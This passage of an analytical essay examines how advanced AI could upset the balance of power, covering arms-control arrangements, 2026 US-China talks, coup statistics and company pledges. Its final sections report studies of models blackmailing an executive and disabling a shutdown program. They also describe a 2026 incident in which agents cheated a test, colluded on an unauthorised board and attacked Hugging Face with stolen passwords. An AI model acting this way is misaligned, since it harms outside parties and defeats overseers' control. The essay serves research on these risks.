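Counting chips also becomes less useful over time. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, then after three years a training run within a fixed limit on computing power could match one that would have needed 27 times as much at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms, which is much easier to hide than chips.

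A shared project would prevent sudden shifts by giving every member the same system at the same time. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this idea with the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, partly because it would have had to accept inspections while the United States still had the bomb. Members of an AI project would have a similar worry about whoever started ahead. They would also have to stop any member from leaving with a copy of the system, and the project's managers from using it to take over.

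Wide distribution requires the least agreement. If anyone could download the best models, no one could gain much of a lead from software alone. But those who owned the most chips could still run the most copies. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that open release would also help terrorists, and gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. Threats of retaliation do little to deter a group that wants to die or that nobody can find.

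| Arrangement | What it does best | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Verified limits | Slow the shifts that tempt states to attack | Better algorithms make chip counts misleading |
| Shared development | Gives members equal strength | One member or the managers take control |
| Wide distribution | Prevents a monopoly on software | Small groups gain dangerous abilities |

Governments could combine these arrangements by limiting the most powerful systems, sharing tools that mainly help defenders, and leaving weaker models open. Verified limits address the commitment problem most directly, because they slow the shift in power and don't rely on the rising side's promises. But the limits would probably hold for years rather than generations, because algorithms keep improving.

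### Agreements and talks in late 2026

By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. On 25 September they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI.

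The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. China's state news agency described Xi's position more generally, as keeping AI under human control. The reported terms include no inspections and don't define a major military action.

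Competition continued during the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, as Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and China objected. In bargaining terms, such restrictions stop China from overtaking the United States, but they could also make China expect to be weaker later, which tempts a state to act early. In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected any global regulation to control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

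AI companies have a commitment problem of their own, because a company that stops alone may fall behind. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September, the news agency ANI reported that Dario Amodei had called on the industry to coordinate the pace of progress and had committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

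On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

| Condition | What these measures contribute | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| No sudden shifts in strength | A proposal to coordinate the pace of progress | Any binding limit |
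| Visible capabilities | Incident warnings, shared testing methods, outside evaluators | Inspections that a rival state would trust |
| Defence not much harder than attack | Possibly, warnings that help the other side repair weaknesses | Limits on hacking |
| Retaliation that survives a first strike | Human involvement, which may prevent some accidental launches | Limits on tracking or disabling nuclear forces |
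| AI that obeys its controllers | Tests, audits and internal controls | Enforcement |

The measures help most with visibility and least with preventing sudden shifts in power, which are the main danger in both bargaining models. They improve visibility only to a limited extent, because an evaluator inside OpenAI can reassure the American public without reassuring the Chinese government.

### How long could a balance last?

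An agreement with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% raises the chance of lasting a century to 90%. But any fixed yearly risk makes collapse almost certain over a long enough time.

An agreement has a real chance of lasting for ever only if its yearly risks of collapse add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total is 2%, and the agreement has about a 98% chance of never collapsing. If the risk is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the total grows without limit and the agreement eventually fails, though it still has about an 87% chance of lasting a million years.

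Human agreements rarely become steadily safer, because leaders die, their successors interpret the terms differently, and new technology changes who would win a war. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove many of these causes of change. An AI system doesn't age, and its controllers can store exact copies in many places and compare them to correct errors. The systems could preserve a detailed record of what the parties wanted and apply it to cases nobody foresaw. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more if the world's main powers gave it enough force to defend itself.

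AI systems could solve the commitment problem if they had the power to enforce a rising state's promises and were outside that state's control. The parties would have to be very sure that the systems were aligned before giving them that power. Comparing copies of a system corrects random damage, but it can't reveal a mistake in the original, because every copy would contain it.

The same methods could make a bad arrangement permanent. If the great powers of 1850 could have enforced an agreement forever, they might have preserved their empires and kept women from voting. An agreement made today could give most of the resources in space to whichever countries are ahead in AI, or protect a dictator's rule against every later generation. People who had no say in the agreement, including everyone not yet born, would have no way to change it.

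Letting the parties amend the agreement would make mistakes easier to correct, but a party that grew strong enough to dominate the process could rewrite the terms in its favour. An expiry date has a similar weakness, because any party that expected to be weaker by then would have reason to attack before the protection ended. A safer design might make only a few rules permanent, such as a ban on attacking other parties or seeking a decisive advantage, and leave everything else open to change.

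## Would those with the means try to seize control?

A ban on seeking a decisive advantage matters only if somebody would otherwise seek one. AI could give a president, a company head or an AI system the means to take over without giving any of them a reason to try. The record of past coups is the best evidence about which people try. AI systems have no such record, but some have already gone far beyond what their controllers allowed.

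### How often people have tried

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced a widely used list of coups that the pair still update. (Jonathan Powell is not the Powell of the bargaining models.) Powell and Thyne count illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the country's leader. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 2002 coup attempt against Hugo Chávez, who was detained for two days, counts as a failure. The list is provisional. It includes a tentative entry for an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and Powell and Thyne have warned of substantial revisions.

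The list has 491 coup attempts between 1950 and 2023, of which 245 succeeded. That is about four attempts a year for every 100 countries. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, has 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54%. Counting its 281 conspiracies as failures lowers the rate to 41%, which still leaves out plots that were never discovered.

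Coups are much more common under some governments than others.

| Type of dictatorship | Share of country-years | Share of coup attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule by a group of officers | 5.6% | 22% | About 16 |
| Rule by one strongman | 13% | 23% | About 7 |
| Rule by a dominant party | 22.6% | 16.7% | About 3 |

Long-established democracies hardly ever have military coups. Poverty predicts coups that replace a whole ruling group, but not those that replace one leader with another from the same group.

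Success rates vary much less, and stay close to half under most kinds of government, probably because plotters wait until their chances look good. The rate therefore reflects only plots that somebody thought worth trying, and a randomly chosen general would probably succeed much less often.

Leaders also overthrow their own constitutions. Goldsmith (2024) verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, about two a year worldwide. He counts only sudden, illegal power grabs by sitting leaders, which excludes gradual takeovers like the one in Venezuela. *Incumbent takeovers*, which introduces a separate dataset, reports that scholars see a growing number of leaders subverting democracy from within. The history of these takeovers is more relevant to a rich democracy than the history of army plots.

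Leaders who take power illegally are also in danger afterwards. According to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, 51% of the 308 leaders who came to power irregularly between 1945 and 2015 also lost it irregularly, compared with 14.5% of leaders who took office by normal means.

### Why the past may be a poor guide

Coups may be rare in rich democracies because few people there want one, or because few people think one would work. We can't tell which from the historical rate alone. Loyal machines could make coups much more likely if poor odds are what deter people, but would change little if few people want one.

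AI could also make plots easier to hide by reducing the number of human helpers they need. Suppose each helper has a 5% chance of giving the plan away. A plot with 20 helpers would stay secret 36% of the time, while one with three would stay secret 86% of the time. Machines that obey the new ruler could also protect him or her from later plots, which would make power worth more to anyone thinking of seizing it.

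On the other hand, most past coups happened in countries with weaker institutions than the countries where the leading AI companies work. Company heads have almost no record of staging coups. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage one. The nearest cases he could offer were American companies, such as the fruit company behind the term "banana republic", that backed coups in much poorer countries. Arms makers have always needed soldiers to use what they sell, so they may have held back more because they lacked the means than because they lacked the ambition.

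### Reasons to act and reasons to hold back

Some plotters want power or money. Others act out of fear. Idi Amin, for example, seized power in Uganda in 1971 while President Obote was trying to remove him from his military command. Others claim to be saving the country, like the officers who overthrew Niger's President Tandja in 2010 after he tried to stay for an unconstitutional third term.

Fear and a sense of duty may be especially strong among people who think AI will decide the future. In a 2017 email that later became public through a lawsuit, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Elon Musk about the danger of an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one. They also objected that the terms Musk wanted could let him become a dictator if he chose to, although he had told them he didn't want to control the final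 system. The email shows that people building AI already saw one another as possible dictators in 2017, though not that anyone planned to seize power.

Davidson thinks company heads are quite likely to use AI to increase their influence gradually. He told AXRP that Musk was already doing this by changing the instructions of his company's chatbot, Grok, to promote political views he liked. But Davidson thinks most executives may be unwilling to secretly make AI systems loyal to one person.

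The same person may feel several of these pressures at once. A simple rule for when a purely calculating person would attempt a takeover is:

pS − m > (1 − q)W

Here p is the chance of success and S is the value of success to the plotter. W is the value of carrying on as before, m is the burden on the plotter's conscience, and q is the chance that a rival will seize power first if the plotter waits. Failure and life under the rival both have a value of zero.

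Suppose a rich company head values success at 100 and their present life at 60.

| What else the company head feels or believes | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% |
| Breaking the law would weigh on them (a cost of 30) | 90% |
| A rival has an even chance of seizing power first | 30% |
| Both of these | 60% |
| Their own rule would be good for the world (success is worth 150) | 40% |

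If AI raises the chance of success from 20% to 50%, the company head now acts in the third and fifth cases but still holds back in the others. At 70%, only a head with strong scruples and no fear of a rival holds back.

Wealthy people have more to lose from a failed attempt to seize control, so they need better odds before they would try. If success is worth 100 and failure 0, someone who values their present life at 95 needs a 95% chance of success, while a colonel who values his at 10 needs only 10%. But wealth restrains only people who expect to keep it. A president who faces prison after leaving office, or a company head whose firm the government is about to seize, has much less to lose by acting. Governments can therefore make a coup more tempting by threatening the freedom or property of someone who already has the means to carry one out.

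People who try to seize power and fail can lose far more than money. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of a Russian mercenary company, marched towards Moscow in June 2023, gave up within a day or so, and died in a plane crash two months later. Fear of exposure deters plotters partly because a plot that investigators discover early will probably fail.

People are less calculating than the rule implies. Many would refuse to join a coup however good the odds. Others misjudge the odds badly, as the plotters in about half of all attempts presumably did.

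### Many people with a small chance each

Even if nearly everyone with the means would hold back, one exception might be enough. Suppose 20 people could attempt a takeover, and each has a 1% chance of trying in any given year. The chance that at least one of them tries is 18% in a year and 87% over ten years. These figures assume that the 20 decide independently, but a weak government could tempt all of them at once, or the punishment of the first to try could deter the rest.

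Reducing the number of people with the means to seize control, the obvious remedy, can increase the risk of a takeover if those who remain are more likely to succeed. If 20 controllers each have a 1% yearly chance of trying, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of a successful takeover within ten years is about 10%. With only two controllers, each just as likely to try but with an 80% chance of success per attempt, it is about 15%. The gap would probably be wider in practice, since people are less likely to attempt something that usually fails.

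### What AI companies have promised

AI leaders have talked about this danger for years.

| Date | Source | Statement or promise |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI's charter | OpenAI will avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" |
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | Superintelligence should not be too concentrated in any person, company or country |
| January 2026 | Dario Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | AI companies are themselves among those who might use AI to seize power |
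| January 2026 | Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks |

The two essays state opinions and bind nobody. OpenAI's charter is a promise, but it doesn't define an undue concentration of power or name an outside body that could decide whether OpenAI had caused one. Anthropic's constitution has more practical force because the company uses it to train its models. A version of Claude that followed it would be an obstacle to anyone inside the company who plotted to seize control. But Anthropic controls that training and could change it.

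Company boards are the next safeguard. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The dispute was not about a coup, but it showed that a board with the legal authority to remove a company head can still be unable to enforce its decision. Anthropic has given a separate trust the power to elect directors, though a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent.

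Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge in its AI principles not to develop AI for weapons, and a year later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A company head who staged a coup would be breaking criminal law, but prosecutors would have to discover the plot before it succeeded, and none of these promises gives them a way to do so.

### Would AI systems want power?

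An AI system might seek power even without ambition or love of status, because power helps with almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. A system with the goal of curing a disease can do more with money, computers and freedom from interference, and it can't finish if someone switches it off. So systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

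Suppose a machine can end up in one of ten rooms, one down the left corridor and nine down the right. If its goal is equally likely to be any of the ten, it will go right nine times out of ten, because going right leaves more rooms within reach.

Critics reply that a tendency to keep options open does not imply a tendency to overthrow governments. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) tested the argument with decision theory, assuming that a system's desires are random. It found a tendency for systems to keep their options open and protect their own desires, but no general tendency to acquire resources. A takeover attempt can also fail, and a system with a modest goal may do better by finishing its work. Developers also train systems to complete tasks for people rather than choosing their goals at random. This training could make systems content with limited goals, or it could teach them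 to pursue any goal relentlessly.

Early experiments were consistent with both views. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models from several companies in fictional office scenarios. When a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, it often tried to blackmail him. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the result shows that models can do this under pressure, but not how often they would do it in real workplaces.

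In tests by Palisade Research the same year, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a program that would have shut it down before it finished some maths problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the models they tested stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. This suggests that the models resisted in order to finish the task, not because they valued survival for its own sake. But the argument about useful power predicts that systems will resist shutdown for this reason.

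### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 the same pattern appeared on a much larger scale in a real incident. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone on its own task. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents assigned to them looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

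The agents' aims were narrow. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about or reach the program that scored the test | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
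| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

None of these motives is political. The agents were trying to pass a test. They had already worked out the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack was unnecessary.

The third row is the best evidence here for the argument that power is useful. Two thirds of these agents showed an interest in access that might help with many things, although their goal was only a test score. But the interest had limits. An agent that coordinated much of the wider cheating effort hoped Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection, although its record ends soon afterwards.

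Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts seldom changed what they did. One agent refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen passwords. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that actually alerted anyone. Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead and treated the other agents as the authority. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when another agent said no.

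The agents also cooperated in a way human plotters rarely manage. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others. Most of the agents were copies of one model, which may explain some of this cooperation. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

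The investigation has serious limits. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and they had no time to check the table of motives carefully. About 5% of the attackers were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigation also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that an inquiry into such questions could take weeks or months.

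One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". It shows that AI systems can organise themselves, gain access nobody gave them, and keep going when they recognise that they have exceeded their authority, but not that they want to rule anyone or would keep pursuing power once their task was over. It also does not show that they would have stopped by themselves. Most of the leading agents stopped because their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

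The incident may be more relevant to coups led by people. One hope for preventing an AI-enabled coup is that AI systems would refuse to take part in something they recognised as wrong. Hundreds of these agents did not have political power as a goal, and many recognised that they were doing wrong, but nearly all of them carried on. A plotter could therefore use AI systems that had no goal of ruling, as long as they kept working on the task.
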